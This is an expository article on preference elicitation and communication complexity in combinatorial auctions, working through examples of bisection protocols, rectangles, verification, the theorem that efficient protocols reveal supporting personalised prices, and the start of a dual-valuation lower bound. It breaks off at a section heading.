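# How much bidders must reveal in a combinatorial auction: preference elicitation and its communication complexity

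## Combinatorial auctions and how communication is counted

In a combinatorial auction, a seller offers several items at once and bidders may bid on combinations of items as well as on single items. In an old, simple version, auctioneers at estate sales would auction the pieces one at a time, then take offers for groups of pieces, and sell a group together whenever the offer for it beat the sum of the separate bids. *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions* (Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg, 2005) lists newer uses in truckload transport, bus routes, industrial procurement and radio spectrum, along with proposals to sell airport arrival and departure slots this way. According to *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015), governments have raised hundreds of billions of dollars from dozens of spectrum auctions.

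The number of possible combinations doubles with every item added, so a bidder stating her preferences in full would soon have to report millions of numbers. Preference elicitation means asking bidders for only selected parts of their preferences. Communication complexity is the branch of computer science that studies how little people can communicate and still reach the right answer when each holds only part of the information. Both bear on how much bidders must reveal before anyone can determine who should get which items.

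### Two bidders and two items

Suppose two companies want two licences to run a mobile network, one for the city of Easton and one for neighbouring Weston. Their values, in millions, are as follows.

| Bundle | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easton only | 4 | 7 |
| Weston only | 4 | 6 |
| Easton and Weston | 12 | 9 |

A *bundle* is any set of items, and a *valuation* is a function that gives one bidder's value for every bundle. For bidder 1 the licences are complements: the pair is worth 12 to her, more than the 4 + 4 she gets by adding up the single licences. Cramton and colleagues give the homely case of a pair of shoes, and the commercial one of a phone operator whose customers like to roam between adjacent cities. For bidder 2 the licences are substitutes, since the pair is worth 9 and the separate values add up to 13. (With more than two items economists give "substitutes"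 a stricter meaning.)

There are four ways to hand out both licences. Giving both to bidder 1 yields a total value of 12, and giving both to bidder 2 yields 9. Giving Easton to bidder 1 and Weston to bidder 2 yields 10, and the reverse yields 11. The *total welfare* is the sum of the bidders' values, and an *efficient allocation* maximises it, here by giving both licences to bidder 1. Bidder 2 values each licence alone more than bidder 1 does, so a seller who looked only at single licences would give him both. That allocation has the lowest total welfare of the four.

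Adding up values across people makes sense only because money can change hands. If one allocation has a higher total value than another, those who gain from it can compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) bases its definition of efficiency on this assumption. It also assumes that the empty bundle is worth nothing, that adding an item never lowers a bundle's value, and that a bidder cares only about what she herself receives. Valuations restricted only by these rules are called *general valuations*. Each bidder is also assumed to know her own valuation and not to revise it on learning someone else's. This assumption fails for an asset that people buy to resell, for example, because a rival's private information bears on the resale price.

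When full efficiency is too much to ask, a procedure can be judged by its *guaranteed share*, the fraction of maximum welfare that it secures whatever the valuations are. (Computer scientists speak of an approximation ratio, and their "2-approximation" is a guaranteed share of 1/2.) One procedure that needs very little communication is to sell all the items as one lot to the bidder who values the full set most, which takes a single number from each bidder. With N bidders, its guaranteed share is 1/N. In any allocation, each bidder's bundle is worth no more to her than the full set, which is worth no more to her than to the winner, so the maximum welfare is at most N times the winner's value. The share can be as low as 1/N. If each bidder wants only one item, a different one for each bidder, and values it at 1, selling everything as one lot yields welfare of 1, while giving each bidder the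 item she wants yields N.

In the licence example, selling the pair as one lot happens to produce the efficient allocation. If bidder 1 had valued the pair at 10 instead of 12, selling it as one lot would have yielded a total value of 10, while splitting it would have yielded 11.

### The full report and three reasons to avoid it

With two items, each bidder has three numbers to report. With L items, each of which can be in or out of a bundle, there are 2^L − 1 non-empty bundles, and a general valuation needs a number for every one. That is 1,023 numbers for ten items, just over a million for twenty and 1,073,741,823 for thirty. A bidder who also cared who received the items she did not win would need a number for each of the N^L possible allocations among N bidders. A billion numbers fit on an ordinary disk, so Nisan and Segal exaggerate when they describe the thirty-item report as beyond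 any machine as well as any human, but someone would still have to work out each value.

Segal's *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* gives three reasons why a seller would want to avoid asking bidders for their full valuations. First, full valuations can be very long. Second, bidders may not yet know their own values, and working them out takes effort. Roughgarden describes a telecom company's value for a set of licences as the profit it expects to earn from them, so a single entry in the valuation can depend on a whole business plan. Third, the more a bidder reveals, the more ways other people have to exploit the information, and those people include the seller if he cannot commit in advance not to use it.

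A procedure can demand little of bidders in one of these respects and a lot in another. Suppose a bidder's value is a whole number from 0 to 3. She can answer whether it is above 1.5 with one bit, and whether it is odd or even with one bit too. But as Segal points out, the second question may take much more effort, because she has to know her value exactly to answer it, while a rough idea is enough for the first. Most of the theory concerns volume, which is the easiest of the three burdens to define.

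The licence example shows that a full report can be unnecessary. Suppose bidder 1 reports that the pair is worth 12 to her and that neither licence alone is worth more than 4. Bidder 2 reports that neither licence alone is worth more than 8 to him and that the pair is worth at most 12. Splitting the licences then yields a total value of at most 4 + 8 = 12, and giving both to bidder 2 also yields at most 12. The seller can therefore maximize total value by giving both licences to bidder 1, without learning the exact value of any of bidder 2's three possible bundles.

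### Protocols: one object and two bidders

Measuring the least communication needed requires a definition that covers every way of conducting the conversation. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced the standard model in 1979. A *protocol* specifies who speaks next given everything said so far, how each speaker chooses her message, and which allocation results at the end. A bidder's message can depend only on her own valuation and on the earlier messages, which everyone hears. The *communication complexity* of a problem is the amount of communication that the best protocol for solving it needs in the worst case. The simplest unit is the bit, a single yes or no. Using an alphabet of k letters instead shortens the conversation by a factor of at most log₂ k, which hardly matters for large problems.

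Segal explains the idea with a simple auction of one object to two bidders. Each bidder has a private value of 0, 1, 2 or 3 for the object, and it should go to whoever values it more, or to either bidder if they tie.

The obvious protocol is full revelation, in which each bidder announces their value. There are four possible values, so each announcement takes two bits and the two bidders send four bits in total.

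Some of that communication is unnecessary. Once bidder 1 has announced her value, bidder 2 can work out the winner and announce it with one bit. This protocol, one-sided revelation, uses three bits in total.

An English auction, in which the price rises, can be even shorter. Each bidder, in turn, says "raise" only if their value exceeds the current price, and otherwise says "stop". Bidder 2 goes first, at a price of 0. If he stops, bidder 1 gets the object. If he raises, the price goes to 1 and bidder 1 chooses. If she stops, bidder 2 gets the object. If she raises, the price goes to 2 and bidder 2 makes the last choice. He gets the object if he raises, and bidder 1 gets it if he stops. The auction takes one, two or three bits, depending on the values.

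Bisection always takes two bits. Bidder 1 says whether her value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and bidder 2 then names the winner. If she said "low", he takes the object unless his own value is 0. If she said "high", he takes it only if his value is 3. He does not need to know her exact value. For example, if she said "low" and his value is 1, he either values the object more than she does or ties with her. The same method works with eight possible values. Bidder 1 says which of four neighbouring pairs contains her value, and bidder 2 names the winner. This takes three bits, compared with six under full revelation.

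The four-value case requires at least two bits. With a single bit, only one bidder would speak, and the allocation would depend on that bidder's value alone. Suppose bidder 1 speaks and her value is 1. Whichever bit she sends, the object goes to the same person whether bidder 2's value is 0 or 3, and in one of those cases that is the wrong person. The same argument applies if bidder 2 speaks instead.

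This argument does not work for protocols in which both bidders speak many times. A more general method covers these protocols, and it begins with a table of all possible states.

### Rectangles

A *state* is a pair of values, one for each bidder. The table below gives the rightful winner in each of the sixteen states.

| | Bidder 2: 0 | Bidder 2: 1 | Bidder 2: 2 | Bidder 2: 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
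| Bidder 1: 0 | either | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bidder 1: 1 | 1 | either | 2 | 2 |
| Bidder 1: 2 | 1 | 1 | either | 2 |
| Bidder 1: 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | either |

An outsider who knows the protocol but neither bidder's value listens to the bidders use bisection. At the start, all sixteen states are possible. When bidder 1 says "low", the outsider rules out the bottom two rows. When bidder 2 then takes the object, the outsider rules out the left-hand column, and six states remain.

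A message from bidder 1 can only rule out whole rows, because it depends only on her own value and the earlier messages, which are the same in every state that is still possible. Likewise, a message from bidder 2 can only rule out whole columns. So however long the conversation runs, the remaining states are some set of rows crossed with some set of columns. Computer scientists call such a set a *rectangle*, although the rows and columns need not be next to each other. Roughgarden gives a test for rectangles, which he calls "mix and match": if two states belong to the set, then so do the two states made by swapping bidder 2's values between them.

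The allocation in a correct protocol depends only on the messages, so it must be efficient in every state of the final rectangle.

The bidders tie in the four diagonal states. Suppose two of these states, such as the one where both values are 1 and the one where both are 2, led to the same sequence of messages. By the mix-and-match test, two mixed states would also lead to that sequence: the one where bidder 1 has 1 and bidder 2 has 2, and the one where bidder 1 has 2 and bidder 2 has 1. But bidder 2 must win in the first mixed state and bidder 1 in the second, and a sequence leads to only one allocation. The same contradiction arises for any two diagonal states, so a correct protocol needs at least four different message sequences. A protocol that never uses more than b bits has at most 2^b sequences, so b must be at least 2.

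Computer scientists call a set of states like this diagonal a *fooling set*. The method is useful because it covers every protocol, including protocols nobody has thought of. With k possible values, the diagonal has k states, so the minimum is log₂ k bits.

Counting message sequences does not always give the exact number of bits a protocol needs. Full revelation divides the table into sixteen rectangles and one-sided revelation into seven. The English auction, like bisection, needs only four, whose base-2 logarithm is two, yet it can take three bits because some of its conversations end earlier than others. Some divisions of a table into rectangles also cannot come from any protocol. The logarithm of the number of rectangles is therefore a lower bound on the number of bits, and even the best protocol may need somewhat more.

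### Verification

Even so, finding the smallest division of a table into rectangles is hard for a problem of any size. Researchers usually study an easier task and let the answer stand as a bound on the harder one. Imagine an oracle who knows every bidder's valuation, and therefore knows an efficient allocation, but has to convince an outsider who knows nothing. The oracle makes one public announcement. Each bidder checks it against her own valuation and accepts or rejects it. If everyone accepts, the outsider must be able to conclude that the proposed allocation is efficient. This is *verification*. (The computer scientists' term is nondeterministic communication, which has nothing to do with chance.)

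For the single object, one such announcement might be "Bidder 2 gets the object; bidder 1's value is at most 1 and bidder 2's is at least 1." Both bidders accept it in six of the sixteen states, and in all six bidder 2 is a rightful winner. The oracle needs a set of announcements that includes, for every state, at least one that every bidder would accept. The communication needed for verification is the logarithm of the size of the smallest such set.

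Each announcement corresponds to a rectangle, just as a message sequence does, because each bidder checks it against only her own value. But the rectangles for announcements may overlap. When both bidders have a value of 1, they would accept both the announcement above and its mirror image, which awards the object to bidder 1. The oracle's rectangles therefore only have to cover the table, while a protocol's must divide it up without overlaps.

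Verification gives a lower bound on the communication any protocol needs, although nobody runs an auction this way. Any protocol can serve as a verification scheme if the oracle announces the whole conversation the bidders would have had, and each bidder accepts if her part is what she would have said. This needs no more announcements than the protocol has message sequences, so if verification takes at least b bits, every protocol does too. In the one-object case, the diagonal argument still holds because it doesn't rely on the rectangles being separate. Verification therefore needs four announcements, or two bits, so finding the allocation in this case takes no more communication than proving it. In larger problems, the announcements must contain a set of prices.

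A problem whose solution can be verified with few bits may still need many more bits to solve. Segal reports problems in which the gap is exponential, and it is never larger than that. If verification uses b-bit announcements, the N bidders can go through all 2^b of them in turn, each saying yes or no, until one gets unanimous assent. This takes at most N × 2^b bits.

### Bits and real numbers

So far the values were whole numbers. If they can instead lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the diagonal has infinitely many states, so exact efficiency requires infinitely many possible messages and counting bits is no longer useful. Economists therefore count the real numbers that people must announce and leave out discrete messages, such as the name of a winner. By that measure, allocating the single object efficiently requires one real number, because bidder 1 can announce her value and bidder 2 can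 then name the winner.

However, one real number can encode several. For example, a bidder can send 0.31 and 0.58 as the single number 0.3518 by alternating their digits. Packing a billion values into one number this way would make the count meaningless. Earlier economists ruled this out by requiring messages to vary continuously with the bidders' preferences. That also rules out protocols in which somebody names an allocation, since the allocation switches abruptly as the values change. Under this requirement, allocating the single object would take two real numbers, and Segal reasonably thinks this overstates the difficulty.

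Nisan and Segal block the trick in a different way. A small error in a packed number can cause a much larger error in the values it encodes. For example, changing 0.3518 to 0.3520 changes the second value from 0.58 to 0.50. So they measure the distance between two messages by how different the corresponding sets of states are, and use that distance to count the dimensions of the message space. Packing numbers then doesn't lower the count, and protocols can still mix numbers with discrete choices.

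Their definition also allows conversion between real numbers and bits. A protocol that finds an efficient allocation with d real numbers can, after rounding, come within a small error ε of full efficiency using roughly d × log₂(1/ε) bits, or about ten bits per number for an error of one part in a thousand. For the single object, Segal shows that the bidders must exchange at least log₂(1/ε) bits to be sure that the winner's value is within ε of the highest, and rounding bidder 1's announcement takes hardly more than that. At ten bits per number, one full report on thirty items would take more than ten billion bits.

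The economists' measure, which counts real numbers, can still mislead a seller who would accept a small loss. When two people divide a single uniform good, such as a quantity of fuel, exact efficiency may require infinitely many real numbers. If an error of ε is acceptable, the number of bits needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

### Worst cases and averages

All of these bit counts are for the worst case, meaning the combination of values that produces the longest conversation. The average length may matter more. If all sixteen states of the one-object example are equally likely, the English auction takes 2.125 bits on average, slightly more than bisection. If each bidder instead has a value of 0 with probability 0.9, and the other three values are equally likely, the English auction usually ends with the first "stop" and takes about 1.1 bits on average, well below the two bits that any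 protocol needs in the worst case.

The average amount of communication depends on the probabilities assumed, and strong enough assumptions can make it as low as one likes. Nisan and Segal note that in the extreme case, where a single state is certain, the efficient allocation is known beforehand and nobody needs to say anything. A low average is therefore informative only if the assumed probabilities resemble those of real bidders.

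The standard of success can also be relaxed, by asking for an allocation that is very probably efficient rather than certainly efficient. Segal's example about public goods shows how much communication this can avoid. To put numbers on it, suppose a town of 10,000 people is considering a park that would cost just under 5,000, and each resident independently values it at 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise at 0. About 6,000 residents will value the park, give or take a hundred or so, so building it without asking anyone is almost certainly efficient. But a proof that it is efficient must identify 5,000 residents who value the park, and by Segal's formula even a scheme that succeeds in only half of all cases needs more than 3,600 bits. So when a theorem states that finding an efficient allocation takes a great deal of communication, it matters whether the allocation has to be certainly efficient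 or only very probably so.

### Computation and honesty

None of these measures includes the work of calculating the best allocation from the bidders' reports, which can be hard even when communication is easy. Suppose each bidder wants only one particular bundle. She can report her entire valuation by using one bit per item to name the bundle and giving one number for its value, so an auction with 40 items requires only 40 bits and a number from each bidder. The auctioneer must then choose the non-overlapping bundles with the greatest total value. This problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Cramton and colleagues add that no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best total, however small.

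The opposite case is two bidders with general valuations. Once the auctioneer has both full reports, he can check each of the 2^L ways to divide the L items between the bidders, add their two values, and choose the division with the highest total. This takes about as long as reading the reports, so all the difficulty is in obtaining them.

Nisan and Segal argue that communication is a greater difficulty in practice than computation. Solvers of the early 2000s could already find the best allocation for hundreds of items and thousands of bids. NP-completeness describes only what happens as problems grow without limit, and it relies on an unproven though widely held assumption. The limits on communication are exact for each number of items and need no such assumption. For 40 items and two bidders with general valuations, Nisan and Segal calculate that any procedure with a guaranteed share above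 the 1/2 that comes from selling everything as one lot needs some 16 gigabytes of messages in the worst case, which would take a typist 164 years to enter.

The comparison is a little uneven because the solvers were tested on problems that people gave them, while the 164-year figure assumes the worst valuations anyone could construct. A network would also send 16 gigabytes much faster than a typist could, but the bidders would still have to produce the content. Nisan and Segal concede that average communication might be lower for realistic bidders, but they add that simulations at the time had handled no more than about a dozen items, so there was little evidence for this.

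Every count in this theory assumes that bidders are sincere and follow the protocol. Segal remarks that they could just as well be computers running their programs. Real bidders have reasons to deviate. In one-sided revelation, for instance, a bidder who expected to pay whatever value she announced would announce less than her true value. The lower bounds still hold, because self-interested bidders cannot find an efficient allocation with fewer bits than sincere bidders need. But a seller who wants to rely on a protocol also has to secure honesty, for example through payments that reward it, and working out those payments may take further communication.

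## Why every efficient procedure reveals supporting prices

When the oracle awards the single object to bidder 2, it can announce a price of 1 instead of two limits on the bidders' values, at most 1 for bidder 1 and at least 1 for bidder 2. Bidder 2 accepts if he is willing to buy at that price, and bidder 1 accepts if she is willing not to. Segal's survey shows that every announcement that reveals as little as possible can be stated as a price in this way. In this example, the largest rectangles in which a given bidder is a rightful winner are exactly those described by a price of 0, 1, 2 or 3.

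Nobody mentions a price in the bisection protocol, yet each of its four conversations pins one down.

| Bidder 1 says | Bidder 2 then | What an outsider can infer | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "low" | gives her the object | bidder 2's value is 0 | 0 |
| "low" | takes the object | bidder 1's value is at most 1, bidder 2's at least 1 | 1 |
| "high" | gives her the object | bidder 1's value is at least 2, bidder 2's at most 2 | 2 |
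| "high" | takes the object | bidder 1's value is 2 or 3, bidder 2's is 3 | 3 |

Nisan and Segal proved that every procedure that finds efficient allocations also reveals supporting prices, for any number of items and bidders. With several items, however, "price" has to mean something more general than a single number for each item.

### Personalised and nonlinear prices

In the licence example, the efficient allocation gives both licences to bidder 1. Suppose the seller posts one price for each licence. Bidder 2 values Easton at 7 and Weston at 6, and so is content to buy nothing only if Easton costs at least 7 and Weston at least 6. Both licences together then cost at least 13, but bidder 1 values them at 12 and will not pay more than that. So no prices for the individual licences lead both bidders to the efficient allocation.

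The seller could add a separate price for the pair, say 12, and show both bidders the same list. Bidder 1 would then buy the pair and bidder 2 would buy nothing. But the seller could raise at least 13 at those prices by selling the licences to different bidders, so he would not choose this allocation. He could instead give each bidder her own licence prices and let the pair cost their sum. To prefer selling both licences to bidder 1, he would have to charge her at least as much for each as he charges bidder 2, so the pair would again cost her at least 13. In this example the prices have to be *nonlinear*, meaning that a bundle's price need not be the sum of its items' prices, and *personalised*, meaning that bidders can face different lists.

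Let uᵢ(k) be bidder i's value for allocation k, and pᵢ(k) the price on her list for what she gets in that allocation. The prices *support* allocation k if they meet two conditions:

(1) uᵢ(k) − pᵢ(k) ≥ uᵢ(k′) − pᵢ(k′) for every bidder i and every allocation k′

(2) Σᵢ pᵢ(k) ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ(k′) for every allocation k′

The first condition means that no bidder would rather have a different bundle at the prices on her own list. The second means that no other allocation would bring the seller more revenue.

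Nisan and Segal show in Proposition 1 that a protocol finds an efficient allocation in every state if and only if its messages also determine supporting prices. This means that each complete conversation can be assigned prices that support the resulting allocation in every state that could have produced that conversation. Nobody has to announce these prices, since an outsider who knows the protocol can work them out from the messages.

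### The proof

One direction takes a single addition. Suppose some prices support k. Add up condition (1) over all the bidders:

Σᵢ uᵢ(k) − Σᵢ pᵢ(k) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ(k′) − Σᵢ pᵢ(k′)

Then add condition (2). The prices cancel, which leaves Σᵢ uᵢ(k) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ(k′). So no allocation has higher total welfare than k.

For the other direction, start with any protocol that always finds an efficient allocation. Suppose that a conversation m has just ended and that the protocol has chosen k. Each bidder's part in m is consistent with some of her possible valuations and rules out the rest. Set her price for each alternative k′ to the largest advantage over k that it could still have for her:

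pᵢ(k′) = the largest value of uᵢ(k′) − uᵢ(k) among the valuations of bidder i consistent with m

If there is no largest value, take the smallest number that none of them exceeds. The price of k is zero, and an alternative that is certainly worse for her than k has a negative price.

Condition (1) holds by construction. Bidder i's true valuation is consistent with m, so her value for k′ exceeds her value for k by at most pᵢ(k′), and paying that price cancels any gain.

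Condition (2) requires that the prices for each k′ add up to no more than zero. Their sum adds each bidder's largest possible advantage from k′ over k, and these advantages may come from valuations that are not the bidders' true ones. But the states consistent with a conversation m form a rectangle, so any valuation of one bidder consistent with m can occur together with any such valuations of the others. The valuations that give the largest advantages therefore form a possible state, or a limit of possible states. The protocol chooses k in every state consistent with m, and since it is always right, k′ cannot have higher total welfare than k in any of them. So the largest advantages add up to at most zero, which completes the proof.

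The proof also works for the oracle's announcements, so verifying that an allocation is efficient is equivalent to announcing it with supporting prices. With a small change, the proof also covers approximate efficiency. If the protocol guarantees total welfare within ε of the maximum, the largest advantages add up to at most ε, and another allocation can raise at most ε more revenue than the chosen one.

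### The construction with two licences

In the partial reports that settled the allocation in the licence example, bidder 1 reported a value of 12 for the pair and at most 4 for each licence alone, while bidder 2 reported at most 8 for each licence alone and at most 12 for the pair. The seller gave both licences to bidder 1, so bidder 1's advantages are measured against the pair and bidder 2's against getting nothing.

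| Bundle | Bidder 1's largest advantage over the pair | Bidder 1's price | Bidder 2's largest advantage over nothing | Bidder 2's price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 − 12 = −12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easton only | 4 − 12 = −8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Weston only | 4 − 12 = −8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Easton and Weston | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The table adds 12 to every price on bidder 1's list to remove the negative numbers. This affects neither condition, because it lowers her payoff from every option by 12 and raises the revenue from every allocation by 12.

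At these prices bidder 1 gains nothing from any bundle, so she has no reason to turn down the pair. Bidder 2 would lose 1 on Easton, 2 on Weston and 3 on the pair, so he prefers to buy nothing. Each of the four ways to hand out both licences brings in 12.

The allocation that gives Easton to bidder 1 and Weston to bidder 2 has a revenue of 12, the sum of the highest value bidder 1 might have for Easton, 4, and the highest bidder 2 might have for Weston, 8. Bidder 2's true value for Weston is only 6. But each bidder's report limits only that bidder's own values, so values of 4 and 8 are still possible together, and the seller must be right in that case too. If bidder 2 had said only that Weston was worth at most 9 to him, splitting the licences might have yielded 13, and the seller would have had to ask another question.

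The theorem fails without this independence. In the single-object example, an announcement that bidder 2 values the object exactly 1 more than bidder 1 does would prove that bidder 2 should get it. The announcement is true when the values are 0 and 1, which requires a price between 0 and 1, and also when they are 2 and 3, which requires a price between 2 and 3. No price works in both cases, even if the two bidders can face different prices. The announcement avoids revealing a price because neither bidder could make or check it from her own value alone.

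For independence, the proof needs only that every combination of the bidders' possible valuations could occur, and that each bidder's messages depend only on her own valuation and what she has heard. The values may still be statistically related. For example, two phone companies may both value Easton highly because the city is growing. Economists call the second requirement "privacy preservation", an unfortunate name, as Nisan and Segal admit, since it does not limit what bidders disclose during the conversation.

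### What the prices give away

Bidder 1's list shows an outsider that the pair is worth at least 12 to her and at least 8 more than either licence alone. It doesn't reveal her exact values, because a bidder who valued Easton at 9, Weston at 11 and the pair at 20 would also choose the pair, gaining 8 on it against 5 on Easton and 7 on Weston. Bidder 2's list would also fit someone who had no use for either licence. The differences in price set only upper limits on how much more each alternative could be worth to a bidder than the chosen option.

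The prices can also contain less information than the bidders reported. Bidder 1 reported that the pair was worth exactly 12, but "at least 12, and at least 8 more than either licence alone" would have been enough. Had bidder 2 reported his exact values of 7, 6 and 9, the construction would have put those numbers on his price list, and the other three allocations would have raised 11, 10 and 9. Revenue below 12 is a sign that he told the seller more than necessary. In the least informative messages that prove efficiency, every allocation raises the same revenue, as it does in the table.

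The supporting prices follow from what the bidders say, whether or not anyone pays anything, so bidder 1 need not pay 12. A protocol that reveals supporting prices can still be vulnerable to lying, since a bidder may be able to change the prices she faces by misreporting her values.

### From Hayek to Proposition 1

By the First Welfare Theorem, any allocation with supporting prices is efficient, which is the easy half of Proposition 1. By the Second Welfare Theorem, every efficient allocation has supporting prices, and someone with full information about the economy can construct them. With prices this general, the construction is trivial because each bidder's price for a bundle can be set to her value for it. She is then indifferent between all bundles, and the seller's revenue from any allocation equals its total welfare. But anyone who knew all the valuations could allocate the items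 directly, without prices. In Proposition 1, the prices instead come from what the bidders have said, which may be far less than their full valuations.

Friedrich Hayek made a similar claim in a 1945 essay against central planning. He argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among individuals, that they cannot send all of it to a central board, and that prices condense what each person needs to know about everyone else. He compared prices only with full reporting to the centre. He left open whether some other system could work, writing that "nobody has yet succeeded in designing an alternative".

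In the 1970s Leonid Hurwicz, and separately Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, formalized the claim for economies with divisible goods and convex preferences, meaning roughly that people like a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of the two. They asked how many real numbers it takes to prove that nobody can gain without someone else losing. An ordinary market, with one price per good that is the same for everyone, needs the fewest numbers of any method whose messages vary continuously with preferences. With N people and L goods, N(L − 1) numbers are enough to state the prices and who consumes what. James Jordan later proved that the market is the only such method that needs this few numbers and leaves nobody worse off than they started.

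These results left open whether a discontinuous method, or one with slightly longer messages, might work without prices. Ordinary prices may also fail to exist when items are indivisible, as in the example of the two licences. Andreu Mas-Colell had proposed personalised, nonlinear prices in 1980, and other economists later applied them to combinatorial allocation, but they showed only that such prices are sufficient to prove efficiency.

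Parkes (2002), in *Price-Based Information Certificates for Minimal-Revelation Combinatorial Auctions*, came closer. He used linear programming duality to show that certain price-based certificates, which are partial statements of the bidders' preferences, are necessary and sufficient for computing an efficient allocation in an auction where honesty is each bidder's best strategy. His proof of necessity covers only some of the languages in which bidders might communicate. Nisan and Segal's argument needs no such restriction, because it uses only the rectangles that the messages produce.

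### Budget sets

Many allocation problems involve no money, and the goal need not be to maximize total value. In *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, Segal (2007) replaced price lists with *budget sets*, which are menus of alternatives. The oracle proposes an alternative and gives each person a menu. Each person accepts if nothing on her menu is better for her than the proposal. A price list is one such menu, since it offers every bundle with a payment.

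The same construction works more generally. After a conversation has shown that some alternative x is desirable, each person's menu consists of everything that, given what she has said, cannot be better for her than x. The goal satisfies a condition that Segal calls intersection monotonicity if x always remains desirable when people's preferences change but x is still the best choice on every menu. Segal proves that every protocol for achieving a goal must reveal supporting menus if and only if the goal satisfies this condition. Such goals include exact efficiency, approximate efficiency, and finding an allocation in which nobody would rather have someone else's share.

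They also include stable matching, in which firms hire workers and no firm and group of workers could all become better off by matching with each other instead. For each firm and worker who are not matched, either the firm goes on the worker's menu or the worker goes on the firm's. With 10 firms and 20 workers, announcing the menus and the matching takes fewer than 300 bits, while one firm's complete ranking of all possible groups of workers would take more than 19 million. If firms regard workers as substitutes, a well-known procedure of offers and rejections finds a stable matching in at most about 4,600 bits, by Segal's formula.

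For some goals, people can communicate enough without revealing menus. Suppose a diner can choose between soup, fish and stew, and any dish will do unless it is the one she likes least. If she says that soup is not her least favourite, soup is acceptable. But nobody knows whether she prefers it to the fish or to the stew, so her menu can safely include only soup, and choosing soup from that menu would not show that it is acceptable. Other goals run against people's preferences, such as giving an object to whoever values it *less*, and no price can verify them. A winner who accepts the object at some price would still accept it if his value rose, although he might then no longer be the right winner.

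### Are these still prices?

A sceptic could object that prices this general have little to do with ordinary prices. Bidder 1's list has each licence at 4 and the pair at 12, so in a shop she would buy them separately and save 4. She could also buy Easton for 4 and resell it to bidder 2, whose list has it at 8. The seller has to forbid both. Ordinary prices are also useful partly because they are short, whereas these lists need an entry for every bundle and every bidder, and in the trivial construction they are the valuations themselves.

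Personalised and complex prices have drawbacks, so auction designers try to limit their use. Day and Lubin (2025), in *Pricing Valid Cuts for Price-Match Equilibria*, add "artificial items" to auctions that would otherwise need personalised bundle prices, so that all bidders can face the same prices. The auction in *Adaptive Pricing in Combinatorial Auctions* makes its prices more complex only when the simpler kind cannot clear the market.

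Still, Segal has a good reason to use the word "prices". His procedure for finding the least informative menus starts with menus that prove an allocation efficient, then shrinks each person's menu in turn as far as it can while preserving the proof. In an economy with divisible goods and smooth convex preferences, this yields ordinary market prices, the same for everyone. In an economy with money and indivisible items, where preferences need not be convex, it yields personalised, nonlinear prices. The same procedure produces both kinds of prices, and both let each person choose knowing only her own preferences while keeping everyone's choices compatible.

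The objection does count against reading the theorem as a full vindication of Hayek. In the abstract of his survey, Segal presents the result as formalising Hayek's insight that prices are the minimal communication needed for coordination. But Hayek also expected prices to summarise briefly what people know. Proposition 1 shows that prices are necessary, yet for general valuations they can be as long as a bidder's full report.

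## The exponential lower bound and its premises

A supporting price list can be as long as a full report, and Nisan and Segal show that no protocol can use short lists in every state. They construct a set of states in which each state has only one possible price list and no two states have the same one. With two bidders, the set contains one state for every valuation a bidder could have.

### A valuation that makes every allocation tie

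Suppose two bidders compete for items a and b, and bidder 1's values are v(a) = 3, v(b) = 2 and v(ab) = 6. Now build a valuation for bidder 2 out of hers. His value for a bundle S is the amount she would lose if she held everything and had to give up S:

ṽ(S) = v(all items) − v(items not in S)

This is the *dual valuation* of v.

| Bundle | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 (dual) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 3 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
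| b | 2 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| ab | 6 | 6 − 0 = 6 |

Giving both items to either bidder yields 6. Giving a to bidder 1 and b to bidder 2 yields 3 + 3, and the reverse yields 2 + 4. Every full allocation totals 6 because bidder 2 values what he gets at exactly the amount bidder 1 loses by not having it.

The construction works for any general valuation and any number of items. The dual is also a general valuation, because enlarging S shrinks the remaining bundle, which never increases the amount subtracted. In this example the items are complements for bidder 1 (worth 6 together and 5 in total separately) and substitutes for bidder 2 (worth 6 together and 7 in total separately). With two items, taking the dual always turns complements into substitutes and substitutes into complements.

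### Why tied states need different messages

A state is *tied* if every full allocation has the same total welfare. The seller can choose any full allocation in a tied state, but neither bidder knows that the state is tied, because each knows only their own valuation. A message that both accept in a tied state may also be accepted in other states, where the choice of allocation does matter.

Suppose bidder 1 could instead have valuation w, which differs from v only in that b is worth 3. The dual of w is 3 for a, 3 for b and 6 for the pair. There are two tied states, v with its dual and w with its dual. If both led to the same message, the two mixed states would also lead to it, by the mix-and-match test. The total welfare in the mixed states is as follows.

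| Allocation | v with the dual of w | w with the dual of v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both items to bidder 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Both items to bidder 2 | 6 | 6 |
| a to bidder 1, b to bidder 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| b to bidder 1, a to bidder 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

Giving b to bidder 1 and a to bidder 2 is the only inefficient allocation in the middle column and the only efficient one in the right-hand column. No allocation is efficient in both mixed states, so the two tied states need different messages, even though v and w differ in only one number.

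Nisan and Segal prove the general case with prices. A bidder's gain is her value for a bundle minus its price. At supporting prices, each bidder's gain is at least as high in the chosen allocation as in any other. The gains add up to total welfare minus the seller's revenue. In a tied state, total welfare is the same in every allocation and revenue is highest in the chosen one, so the sum of the gains is lowest there. Since each gain is also highest there, no gain can vary between allocations. For each bidder, the price of every bundle therefore differs from its value by the same amount. If the empty bundle costs nothing, each bidder's prices equal her values, which are 3, 2 and 6 for bidder 1, and 4, 3 and 6 for bidder 2.

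Two different tied states therefore cannot share supporting prices. The messages of any efficient protocol determine supporting prices (Proposition 1), so the two states cannot share a message either.

### One number for every bundle

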